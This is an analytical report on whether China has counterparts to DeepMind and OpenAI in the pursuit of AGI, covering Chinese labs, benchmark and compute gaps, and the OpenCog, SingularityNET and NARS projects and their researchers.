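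This does not mean that the survey overlooked 20 Chinese AGI projects. Some of the organisations declared their interest later. Huawei's engineers discussed approaches to AGI as early as 2017, but the company formally entered the field only in May 2021. Hannas and colleagues also defined "general AI" more loosely, as software that copes with new situations on its own, whether or not it comes close to human ability. Several of the brain-science institutes they listed mostly mapped brains, and Fitzgerald and colleagues excluded comparable American and Japanese programmes as basic neuroscience.

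Hannas's team at CSET then looked at what Chinese scientists were publishing. In a 2023 study, the team listed about a dozen abilities that AI still lacked or had only in part, such as reasoning, common sense and learning from few examples. They searched for these abilities in Chinese and English in large databases of papers from 2018 to 2022, including China's main collection of academic journals. An expert helped to sort the results, and the team then searched for more papers by the most interesting authors. They discarded thousands of papers on routine applications such as self-driving cars, and kept 850 that they considered steps towards AGI.

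These papers had more than 2,000 authors, affiliated with 370 Chinese institutions. Peking University came first with 153 papers, followed by the Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation with 152 and Tsinghua University with 139. Two of the ten most prolific authors were researchers at the Institute of Automation's Research Center for Brain-Inspired Intelligence, which supports the survey's decision to treat the centre as a serious project.

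CSET calculated that five Beijing institutions accounted for 70 per cent of the 850 papers. That is probably too high, because CSET added up the five institutions' separate totals, which counts a paper twice if it has authors at two of them.

The study is good evidence that many Chinese scientists were working on problems relevant to AGI, but much weaker evidence that they were trying to build it. Only 61 of the papers discussed AGI in general, and the team included the rest because it thought their topics would help develop AGI. CSET acknowledges that other researchers can't reproduce those choices. The team did not run the same search on American or British papers, and doing so would surely have produced a long list too. The papers date on average from 2021, so many appeared after Goertzel's message.

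But some of this evidence was already available to him. In September 2020 the CSET team had published a smaller English-language study based on 352 Chinese papers about brain-inspired AI.

### Whether Goertzel was right at the time

Neither the survey nor the Chinese-language research identifies an organisation in China that had AGI as its stated aim in 2020 and an AGI effort close in size to DeepMind's or OpenAI's. Baidu, Tencent and Huawei had the money for an effort of that size, but none had publicly committed to one. The gap in size was wide, although size is an imperfect guide to ability, as Fitzgerald and colleagues point out.

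Goertzel exaggerated when he said that China lacked even small projects like his own. The Research Center for Brain-Inspired Intelligence was aiming at human-level AI and was in the same size band as OpenCog and SingularityNET. Horizon's Chinese-owned laboratory in California also had AGI as its mission. If Goertzel meant only independent, open-source projects, he was nearly right, since the only Chinese one in the survey is He4o. But his argument was about influence on AGI, and there seems to be no reason to count a state research centre for less than an independent project of the same size.

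He also missed the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which CSET says China set up in 2020, the year he was writing. It was the country's first state-founded AI institute with AGI in its name. The Ministry of Science and Technology and the city of Beijing backed it, and Zhu Songchun returned from the University of California, Los Angeles, to run it. Hannas and colleagues reported in 2022 that it planned to employ a thousand researchers.

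The institute was new and had no results, so it was not yet a counterpart to DeepMind, and its founding does not refute what Goertzel said about the large laboratories. But it is evidence of the AGI drive in China that he failed to find. Fitzgerald and colleagues also missed the institute. They collected most of their data between June and September 2020, and their finding that no government had a large AGI project was soon out of date.

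## Whether China now has counterparts to DeepMind and OpenAI

Zhipu AI, a future rival of DeepMind and OpenAI, already existed when Goertzel wrote his message. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded the company in Beijing in 2019, and it began releasing its GLM series of large language models in March 2021, according to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the US government. Goertzel did not mention Zhipu, and it is not among the 72 projects in the 2020 survey. It now calls itself Z.ai and is one of several Chinese companies that invite comparison with the Western labs.

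### Six companies and four tests

A Chinese counterpart to DeepMind or OpenAI should name AGI as its aim, have models that perform near the frontier, have devised important methods of its own, and have the staff, money and compute (chips and data centres) to keep going. Original methods matter because Goertzel expected Chinese institutions to copy a Western AGI, and a lab that only copied would fit his prediction. DeepMind and OpenAI met all four criteria in 2020.

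| Lab | AGI as its aim | Results | Original methods | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Yes | About eight months behind in April 2026 | Strongest record of the six | New investors, but short of compute |
| Moonshot AI | Yes | Strongest Chinese showing in July 2026 | Some | A start-up, short of compute |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Yes | About six months behind in June 2026 | Some | Stock-market money, small revenue |
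| Alibaba (Qwen) | Yes, alongside its other businesses | Open models probably behind Z.ai's in June 2026 | Some | Large |
| ByteDance | Yes, alongside its other businesses | Less evidence from outside testers | Some | Large |
| Tencent | A hope of its chief AI scientist | Less evidence from outside testers | Less clear | Large |

In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian argues that several Chinese labs are pursuing AGI, although many Western observers treat DeepSeek as the only one. Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, talks of building a brain that understands language and images, giving it hands and feet, and letting it learn from the results of its actions. Alibaba's chief executive expects AI to improve itself through such contact with the physical world until it surpasses what people have taught it. ByteDance names one of its research programmes as a route to AGI.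 Such statements require little commitment, and Zhang made his shortly before Z.ai sold shares to the public. Qian accepts that commercial motives play a part, but doubts that they fully explain the statements, because founders, academics and state scientists express such similar ideas.

At Tencent, AGI seems so far to be mainly the aim of one senior employee. NDTV reports that Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who is now the company's chief AI scientist, said at an event in Beijing that his "personal goal" was to establish a long-term AGI organisation in China. This suggests he does not think Tencent is one yet.

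DeepSeek has the best claim to original methods. Its best-known idea is a change to reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The usual approach needs a second large network to estimate how well the model should do on each problem. DeepSeek's researchers instead had the model answer each question many times and rewarded each answer by how it compared with the group's average, which saves a lot of memory and computation. In January 2025 they used the method to train R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, and published how they did it. OpenAI had released a reasoning model four months earlier but kept its method secret.

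Researchers elsewhere have since adopted DeepSeek's technique, but it mostly makes a known kind of model cheaper to train. Goertzel's doubt in 2020 was about radical innovation, and DeepSeek has shown less of that. Its models are also less impressive than its fame suggests. In April 2026, American testers at CAISI found that its V4 Pro model was about eight months behind the frontier.

Moonshot AI has risen faster. In November 2025 its best model was Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI rated below older American models, such as GPT-5 and Opus 4, at software engineering and hacking. In its first month, it had a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek's R1 had in its first month. On 16 July 2026, Moonshot announced Kimi K3. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that a network learns in training, and is by far the largest open-weight model, meaning one that anyone can download, run and modify.

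Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) describes the reaction to Moonshot's Kimi K3. On Arena, which ranks models by asking people which of two answers they prefer, Kimi K3 came ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible parts of websites. It also ranked above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 for text and cost 40 per cent less. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) compares the scores Moonshot published on 35 benchmarks with those of the American models. Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot chose the benchmarks, so these counts probably flatter its model, but Fable 5 was still ahead on most of them.

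Moonshot's main contribution to method also builds on someone else's work. An American researcher devised Muon, a rule for adjusting a network's parameters during training, and tried it on small models. Moonshot's engineers then found out how to keep it stable in very large ones. Original Chinese work in this field typically extends existing methods in this way, as does plenty of Western research.

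More is publicly known about Z.ai's finances than about those of the other two start-ups. It became the first major Chinese AI developer to go public when it listed in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, at a value of $7 billion. By mid-July it was worth $65 billion, about 600 times its 2025 revenue. That revenue was only $105 million, although CAISI notes that it had doubled every year since 2022. Z.ai can raise money easily as long as investors believe in it, but it could not pay for frontier research from what it earns.

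Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent can use their large existing businesses to fund their AI work. They are also hiring from Western labs. ByteDance's head of AI research, Wu Yonghui, was a vice-president at Google DeepMind, and Alibaba recruited another DeepMind researcher, Hao Zhou, to work on its Qwen models. Their budgets are still small by American standards. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan to spend $650 billion in one year, by Brookings' figures. On average, each of the four American companies would spend about nine times as much per year as Alibaba.

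A lab's stated aim can also be a poor guide to what it does. Many researchers in the United States expect AGI to come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. MiniMax, another Chinese start-up, is considered purely commercial by its peers, yet it announced in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. The Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported a system that discovered more than 100 new neural-network designs in two days. Qian points out that neither organisation described its work as self-improvement, though many American researchers would.

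### The state-founded institutes

The state-founded institutes pass the first test more easily than most of the companies, since AGI is their declared purpose. They also differ in approach, favouring embodied systems, which learn by acting, over language models, which learn mostly from text.

Zhu Songchun's Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) chose not to build very large language models. Its slogan is "small data, big task". A language model needs an enormous amount of data to learn essentially one narrow task, predicting the next word. Zhu wants a system that learns many tasks from few examples. It would have built-in values to drive its learning and a real or simulated body to learn the effects of its actions. CSET reports that the institute recruited about 30 leading scientists who had studied at top American and British universities. Zhu told senior state bodies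 that the project was as important as "two bombs, one satellite", China's Cold War programme to build nuclear weapons and launch a satellite.

Its best-known result is Tong Tong, a virtual child that the institute presented in 2024. She moves around a simulated home and sets herself small jobs, such as wiping up spilled milk. Tong Tong illustrates the idea well, but a simulated home is far simpler than the world in which language models already do useful work.

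The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence takes a middle course. In June 2021, six months after Goertzel's message, it announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters that handled both text and images. More recently it has turned to world models, which predict the next state of a scene, whereas language models predict the next word. A system with a world model would plan by simulating the physical effects of each action, rather than by trying out chains of statements as a reasoning model does. The academy predicted that in 2026 world models would become the main route to AGI, and its director, Wang Zhongyuan, considers interaction with people in the physical world a key ability for AGI. Google DeepMind also builds world models.

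The most ambitious project is in Wuhan. In May 2021 the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Huawei and a local development zone announced a "General Artificial Intelligence Platform" for the city. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes a plan to put AI into factories, laboratories and services across the city, so that what it learned there would make it more general and hence more useful. The plan centres on Zidong Taichu, a model that works with several kinds of data, such as text and images. By September 2024 the computing centre that hosts the model was reportedly serving 300 companies.

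A second group, with Zhu as its chief scientist, joined the effort in November 2022. It is building a "social simulator" that uses software agents and combined data about individuals, groups and public services to model how a city behaves. The builders say it will contain a virtual society of millions and help officials foresee problems and monitor people's movements. Zhu presented version 1.0 in October 2024. Three months later, China's main science-funding body included simulations of this kind in its guide to AGI research. Hannas and colleagues take this as confirmation of state support.

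Hannas and colleagues consider the Wuhan project potentially far more important than DeepSeek's early work. They document the builders' intentions, offices, partners and computers well, but they rely mainly on the builders and local officials, and they cite no test showing that contact with a city has made any system more general. The project's technical scale was also modest. Zidong Taichu 3.0 had a claimed 100 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3. The computing centre could run at 400 petaflops in September 2024. If that figure is for the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training, it equals about 400 Nvidia H100 chips, while leading labs train on many thousands.

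Some of the companies share the institutes' interest in physical learning, and Qian suggests a practical reason. A theory in which AGI needs robots and factories favours China, which has a strong manufacturing base but few advanced chips, while one in which it needs only code and compute favours the United States. Each side may believe the theory that suits its existing strengths. So far the language-model route has produced the stronger systems, including in China. On the four tests, the institutes have the aim, state money and some original ideas, but they appear to lack results near the frontier.

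### How far behind the Chinese models are

CAISI measures the gap with item response theory, a method psychologists developed for exams. It gives many models overlapping sets of tasks, then uses the results to estimate each task's difficulty and each model's ability. On its scale, 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. CAISI can then find when the best American models reached a new Chinese model's score. By this method, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released on 16 June 2026, was level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. CAISI thought GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at the time.

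That six-month lag is an average of very different results. The table gives some of CAISI's percentage scores for two Chinese and three American models.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (school mathematics) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
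| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench (turning security flaws into attacks) | 21.4 | – | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

Chinese models do as well as American ones on mathematics and science tests, but almost every model now gets almost everything right, so these tests no longer distinguish the best models. The gap is much larger on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and keeps private, so no developer can have trained on the answers. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test.

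A similar difference appears on long tasks. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by CAISI and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), includes an exercise that allows a rough comparison of this kind. The model has to break into a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take an expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 finished in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models, whose developers don't release the parameters, finished in six and seven. On this exercise, 20 hours was within the horizon of the best closed models but beyond Kimi K3's. This is only one exercise, and nobody was defending the simulated network.

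In the same joint tests, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. But Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The strongest models achieved it in an average of 20.

Later estimates of the gap vary with the models and tests used. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places it level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier on an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, puts Chinese open-weight models only four months behind in general, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state-run China Daily, put the performance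 gap at a record low of about 3 per cent. That figure is hard to interpret, because a 3-point gap on a test where all the models score highly can hide a large gap on harder work.

The trend may also reverse. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned in late November that the lag could reach nine months, citing export controls, the state of China's own chip technology, and the American crackdown on distillation.

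### The gap in compute

The gap in hardware is much wider than the gap in models. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) explains how the group reached that figure.

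Computers turn the electricity they use into heat, so the analysts used the type, size and number of cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the computers in each building could draw. They excluded one zone of the site because its buildings had too few cooling towers for modern AI chips. The computers in the remaining four buildings could draw an estimated 286 megawatts in total.

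Epoch AI then looked for signs that the buildings were in use. One image seemed to show water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans had coloured "ghosts", a blur that indicates movement. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), three of the four buildings were running, with a capacity of 170 megawatts.

The analysts inferred which chips the site held from estimates of Huawei's sales over time, assuming that chips went into service four months after sale. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. A 910C has about 0.76 times the computing power of an Nvidia H100, so the whole site had the computing power of about 81,000 H100s. Colossus 2 has about 14 times as much.

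The 90 per cent confidence interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, which is 3 to 12 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity if the figure for Colossus 2 is right. The conclusion holds across that range. Epoch AI expects a fourth building to open in December 2026 and a fifth in early 2028, which would bring Horinger to about 141,000.

Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese data centres likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, so China does not seem to have a much larger one. They also estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026. At 0.76 H100-equivalents each, these come to roughly 690,000, well below Colossus 2 alone. That total excludes the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies own or rent, which matter a great deal to the leading labs. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce about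 one twenty-fifth as much total compute as Nvidia.

It is less clear how much Chinese labs can do with Chinese chips. Meituan, a food-delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is plausible and how close China is to training frontier models entirely on its own hardware.

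Chinese companies are only about half a year behind despite having so little compute, partly because later labs can skip many of the experiments that failed for the first lab to reach a result. Chinese engineers have also become very good at saving compute. Neither advantage would help as much if a Chinese lab had to go first, because it would have to run the failed experiments itself, with far fewer chips.

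### Why "some months behind" can mislead

A lag in months measures how long ago the leaders were at the followers' current level, not how much better the leaders are now. If time horizons, the length of tasks that models can manage, double every four months, a model eight months behind can manage tasks only a quarter as long as the leader's. If progress speeds up, the difference in ability can grow while the lag stays the same.

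The usual comparisons also start from release dates, so they miss the stronger models that labs have not released. In April 2026, Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, and in CAISI's tests it did far better on ExploitBench than any public model. Chinese labs have unreleased models too, but they seem to hold them back for less time. When Z.ai found that GLM-5.3 was unusually good at hacking, it delayed releasing the model's parameters by two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

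Training a model on a rival's answers, known as distillation, can make a lab look closer to the frontier than it is. The model picks up the rival's skill at the kinds of questions the lab asked, but may not gain the same ability on long or unfamiliar tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes this pattern in Kimi K3, which did well on general benchmarks and poorly at developing cyberattacks. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot, of distilling from Anthropic's models. The scores are at most weak evidence of distillation, since a lab that had trained its model less on hacking would get similar ones. But if distillation does explain much of the Chinese labs' progress, their results overstate what they could do without a leader to follow.

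Other considerations suggest that the gap is smaller than it looks, most clearly in hacking. UK AISI found that open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025 were six to ten months behind the closed frontier. GLM-5.2 was only four months behind on short hacking tasks and seven on long ones. In a report by their two committees, the chairmen of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee write that it is no longer safe to assume a six-month lag in cybersecurity. They cite an American developer's September 2026 finding that Z.ai's newest model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld five months earlier.

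The chairmen are arguing for new rules on Chinese AI, and Barry's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag for GLM-5.3 does not support their claim. The two findings may still be compatible, since one concerns a single skill and the other an index. Either way, a five-month lag would do little to protect a bank or hospital that needs longer to secure its systems.

The best-known tests also compare open Chinese models with closed American ones. ByteDance, for example, keeps its leading models closed, so it could be ahead of Z.ai without figures for open-weight models showing it. The testers also switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Ordinary customers get a more restricted version, while anyone can remove the safeguards from an open model, so the practical difference for a hacker may be smaller than the scores suggest.

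### Goertzel's premise in late 2026

China now has at least three counterparts to DeepMind and OpenAI. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have all produced models within about eight months of the frontier, contributed methods of their own, and said that they are trying to build AGI. Their main weakness is a lack of resources. Alibaba and ByteDance have more money and may well qualify too, although AGI is one of many aims for both. Tencent still seems to be trying to create such a lab.

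No Chinese lab is yet the equal of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to GPT-5.6 Sol in July on benchmarks that Moonshot chose, but OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two months later. None has clearly led the field in general ability, and the shortage of compute makes it hard for one to do so soon.

China's strength is that it has many AI labs. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American labs with a changing group of dozens of Chinese ones. Over the past two years, the lead among Chinese labs has passed from DeepSeek to Z.ai and then to Moonshot, which fits that description. If one lab fails or loses its best people, others can take its place.

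Goertzel's premise was roughly right about large labs in December 2020 but is wrong now. The case that the West will have more influence over AGI now depends on its lead in models and compute, and on how long that lead will last.

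## OpenCog, SingularityNET, Pei Wang and researchers who cross borders

Goertzel's 2020 list of what China lacked included two of his own small projects, OpenCog and SingularityNET. NARS, a reasoning system that Pei Wang has developed in Philadelphia, is a similar project. Wang also proposed the Chinese term for AGI. China's shortage of such projects in 2020 was a handicap if they help to shape AGI, which depends on what they have built and who has used it.

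### OpenCog and Hyperon

The designers of OpenCog think that a general intelligence needs several kinds of reasoning working on one shared memory. Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023), in *OpenCog Hyperon*, trace the idea to Webmind, a New York company of the late 1990s that tried to run many pattern-recognising programs across the internet. The computers of the time were not powerful enough for this. According to his CV, Goertzel managed more than 80 scientists and engineers at Webmind and helped raise $21 million. In 2001 he started another company, Novamente, with a more tightly organised design, and in 2008 much of its code became the open-source project OpenCog.

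The shared memory is a knowledge graph called the Atomspace. In an ordinary graph, each link joins two items, such as "Sophia" and "robot". A link in the Atomspace can join any number of items and can point to other links, so the system can store "Tom doubts that Sophia is a robot" by linking Tom to the whole statement about Sophia. Items and links can also carry data, such as how likely a statement is to be true.

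Several methods read from this graph and write their results back to it. Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) draw uncertain conclusions from the graph's contents. An evolutionary method varies small programs at random and keeps those that do well. Economic Attention Networks divide limited computing time among the system's goals. When one method gets stuck, the system is supposed to translate the problem into a form that another can handle, which Goertzel calls cognitive synergy. Much of the case for OpenCog depends on this working, because without it the system is just separate programs sharing a database.

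By about 2020 the developers had decided that OpenCog was too hard to use and would not scale. Two of them, Alexey Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov, had connected it to Torch, a software library for neural networks, but OpenCog ran far more slowly than the networks, especially on graphics chips. The team chose to rebuild it almost from scratch and named the new system Hyperon.

Hyperon's main novelty is a programming language, MeTTa, whose programs are pieces of the Atomspace. In an example from Goertzel and colleagues, the graph holds three facts: Sam is a frog, Tom is a cat and Sophia is a robot. A program then searches for anything that fits the pattern "*x* is a robot" and supplies the form of the answer, "I know *x* the robot". The interpreter matches *x* to Sophia and returns "I know Sophia the robot". Stored facts can also contain blanks, so a general rule and a particular question can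 fill in each other's gaps. Because programs sit in the same graph as facts, the system can inspect and rewrite its own procedures.

None of this shows that the system can learn a great deal about the world, which language models turned out to do well. In *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, a spring 2026 appeal for partners, Goertzel wrote that the infrastructure existed "in early but scalable form" and that his colleagues were still building a full cognitive architecture on it. The most practical product he mentioned was OmegaClaw, an agent that combines a language model with Hyperon's long-term memory and symbolic reasoning. He was also setting up OpenBGI, which would consist of a foundation to govern the open-source code and a company to sell applications. It was still looking for senior staff and investors.

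### SingularityNET

Goertzel founded SingularityNET in 2017 as a marketplace where anyone could sell AI services without going through a large company. It raised about $36 million that December by selling its own digital token, then called AGI and later AGIX. That was a lot for an independent AGI project, though Alibaba's current three-year AI budget is more than a thousand times as large.

*AI-Based Crypto Tokens* (Mafrur, 2025) explains how the marketplace works. A developer lists a service, such as translation, in a registry on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep. The customer's payment goes into escrow, so neither side has to trust the other. The AI model then runs on ordinary servers, while the blockchain handles only the listing, payment and reputation. One service can also call and pay another automatically, so in principle a complicated task could pass through a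 chain of specialised programs. Token holders vote on some decisions, while a foundation leads strategy and hands out grants.

The marketplace is relevant to AGI because its programs can, in principle, hire one another. Goertzel hoped that many narrow programs doing this would add up to something more general. Mafrur found that adoption had been gradual but was growing, with uses in medical research, language translation, robotics and finance. He also judged that many such projects copy the structure of centralised AI services and only add tokens for payment and voting. His criticism covers about ten projects, but it fits SingularityNET fairly well, since a customer who wants a translation has little reason to care how the payment is recorded.

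SingularityNET's legal seat is a poor guide to where its work happens. The foundation moved from Amsterdam to Zug in 2024. A press release, Newsfile's *SingularityNET Arrives In Switzerland Counseled By STORM Partners* (2024), gives Switzerland's clear rules for digital currencies as a main reason. It says the foundation's partners include Cisco, an American network company; Cardano, a blockchain project; and Hanson Robotics, the Hong Kong maker of the humanoid robot Sophia.

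A month later, SingularityNET joined two similar projects, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol, in the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance. The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET* reports that holders of AGIX could exchange it for Fetch.ai's token, which became the common currency, but each foundation kept its own governance. The alliance's company is in Singapore, according to CryptoRank. Ocean Protocol left in October 2025, saying it wanted independent funding and control of its own token. SingularityNET, which the 2017 survey placed in China and the 2020 survey in the Netherlands, now has a Swiss foundation, an American chief executive and membership in a Singapore-based alliance.

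### Pei Wang and NARS

Wang began his work on reasoning in China, where his 1986 master's thesis at Peking University described a reasoning system that could handle uncertainty, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. He lectured there until 1991, then moved to Indiana University to work at Douglas Hofstadter's research centre, and helped translate Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* into Chinese. His 1995 doctoral dissertation introduced NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System. From 1998 he worked at Webmind, where he became director of research. He has been at Temple University in Philadelphia since July 2001 and was still holding office hours there in spring 2026.

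Wang defines intelligence as the ability to adapt while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system has limited memory and processing power, can receive questions at any moment, and may have to answer before it has considered everything relevant. New evidence can also contradict anything it believes. NARS is called "non-axiomatic" because it treats all its beliefs about the world as open to revision.

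Each belief in NARS has a truth value with two parts. Suppose the system has met four swans, of which three were white. Its frequency for "swans are white" is the number of positive cases, *w*⁺, divided by the total number of cases, *w*:

*f* = *w*⁺ / *w* = 3/4 = 0.75

Its confidence compares the evidence so far with the evidence still to come. The designer picks a constant, *k*, which is usually 1:

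*c* = *w* / (*w* + *k*) = 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8

A fifth swan could bring the frequency down to 3/5 or up to 4/5. Confidence is 1 minus the width of that range, or 0.8. If the system had met 4,000 swans and 3,000 were white, the frequency would still be 0.75, but confidence would exceed 0.999 because one more swan could hardly change the frequency. A single probability of 0.75 does not distinguish these two cases.

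NARS adds together independent bodies of evidence about the same statement. If another source reports one white swan out of four, the total is four out of eight. Frequency drops to 0.5, but confidence rises to 8/9, or about 0.89, because the estimate now rests on more evidence.

NARS also has rules for drawing new conclusions. Suppose it believes that Bob is a swan, with frequency 1 and confidence 0.9. Deduction combines this with its belief that swans are white to conclude that Bob is white. It multiplies the two frequencies to get a frequency of 0.75, and multiplies both frequencies and both confidences to get a confidence of 0.54, which is lower than the confidence of either premise. Generalising from a single example gives even less confidence. With *k* = 1, one white swan can support "swans are white" with a confidence of at most 0.5. Such guesses become useful as evidence accumulates.

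NARS deals with limited time by giving each question, belief and concept a priority. At every step it picks some of them at random, favouring those with high priority, applies its rules to them and stores the results. When memory fills up, it removes items whose priority has stayed low. NARS can report the best answer found so far and replace it if it finds a better one, but it may overlook a relevant belief.

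PLN, the reasoning method in OpenCog, began partly as an attempt to base Wang's ideas on probability theory, so the two projects share some logic as well as history. Wang's own project has remained small. Patrick Hammer, who did his doctorate under Wang, led much of the work on OpenNARS, the open-source version. Wang wrote his 2024 and 2025 papers, on causal inference and spatial sense, with Bowen Xu, another of his doctoral students. The project's applications have included detecting anomalies in smart-city data, with researchers at Cisco, and warning drivers of collisions.

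Wang's work has had some uptake in China, mostly academic. A Shanghai publisher brought out his Chinese-language introduction to his theory of intelligence in 2022 and a research monograph, *Intelligence Theory: The Logic of Adaptation*, in 2026. He has written two papers with Yingjin Xu, a philosopher at Fudan University. Nady Slam and other researchers at Chinese universities worked with him on software to support decisions in a crisis, when information is incomplete and time is short. Wang's list covers only work he took part in, so others in China may have used NARS without him. None of these collaborations was with a large Chinese AI developer, and the most visible corporate interest came from an American company.

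Wang's most widespread contribution in China is probably the term 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*), literally "general artificial intelligence". Hannas and Chang told Kuo, who interviewed them for *The Diplomat*, that Wang proposed it for what Goertzel was calling artificial general intelligence. Goertzel later admitted that he preferred Wang's word order, but he kept his own because he thought people might misread the abbreviation "GAI". Hannas and Chang reject the idea, raised by some Western commentators, that the different word order reflects a different goal. Their team has read thousands of Chinese documents on AI and found the two terms used interchangeably, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence has Wang's term in its name, although he has spent his career in America.

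### Whose researchers are they?

Goertzel, an American who settled in Hong Kong, is no easier to assign to a country. His CV lists contracts connected with US Army intelligence and research for DARPA and IARPA, which fund research for the American military and intelligence agencies. It also lists three Hong Kong government grants between 2010 and 2016 for work on OpenCog with Hong Kong Polytechnic University. The grants paid for six or seven programmers at a time to build video-game characters, toy robots that could learn, and virtual assistants. In 2018 and 2019, the American company Cisco gave the same university two grants of about $150,000 each for AI research with Goertzel.

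The Hong Kong grants made news in February 2026. Mycroft's *Epstein funded AI pioneer, helped him get HK$8.9 million in Hong Kong*, in the *South China Morning Post*, drew on files about the financier and sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that the US Justice Department had released. Mycroft put the government grants at HK$8.9 million or more, about US$1.14 million at the exchange rate in Yeni Şafak's *Epstein funded Hong Kong AI research through disgraced financier's grants* (2026). Epstein had committed at least US$113,000, which helped to secure the grants. Mycroft reported no evidence connecting Goertzel with Epstein's crimes.

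Goertzel explained in *Goertzel vs Epstein* that the grants required matching private funding. By his reconstruction, Epstein contributed $20,000 in 2013, $45,000 in 2014 and $35,000 in 2015. Goertzel said that he regretted taking the money and that Epstein had never influenced the research. By Mycroft's figures, the public grants were about ten times the private contribution, so the Hong Kong government was the main backer. That government is part of the Chinese state in a broad sense, but it has its own budget and was supporting local technology businesses. Anyone could download the resulting code. The work is hard to count as either Chinese influence on AGI or a purely American project.

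Zhu Songchun moved in the opposite direction. After a first degree in China and a doctorate at Harvard, he taught at the University of California, Los Angeles, before returning to China in 2020 to run the Beijing institute. American agencies had funded much of his research. Newsweek's *U.S. Gave $30 Million to Top Chinese Scientist Leading China's AI "Race"* (2023) puts the total at $30 million. If that is right, the American government spent far more on the man who now leads China's best-known AGI institute than the Hong Kong government spent on OpenCog.

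Yao Shunyu, now at Tencent, is a generation younger. He studied at Tsinghua and earned his doctorate at Princeton. ReAct, a paper he led there, describes a method in which a language model alternates between reasoning in words and taking actions, such as looking something up, and uses each result to decide what to do next. Many AI agents now work in roughly this way, including agents from companies Yao never worked for. After Princeton he joined OpenAI, and in 2025 he left for China. Tencent gained his experience and judgement, but the published idea was already available to everyone.

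| Researcher | First degree | Doctorate | Main institution in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Goertzel | United States | United States (Temple) | SingularityNET, Switzerland |
| Pei Wang | China | United States (Indiana) | Temple University, United States |
| Zhu Songchun | China | United States (Harvard) | Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, China |
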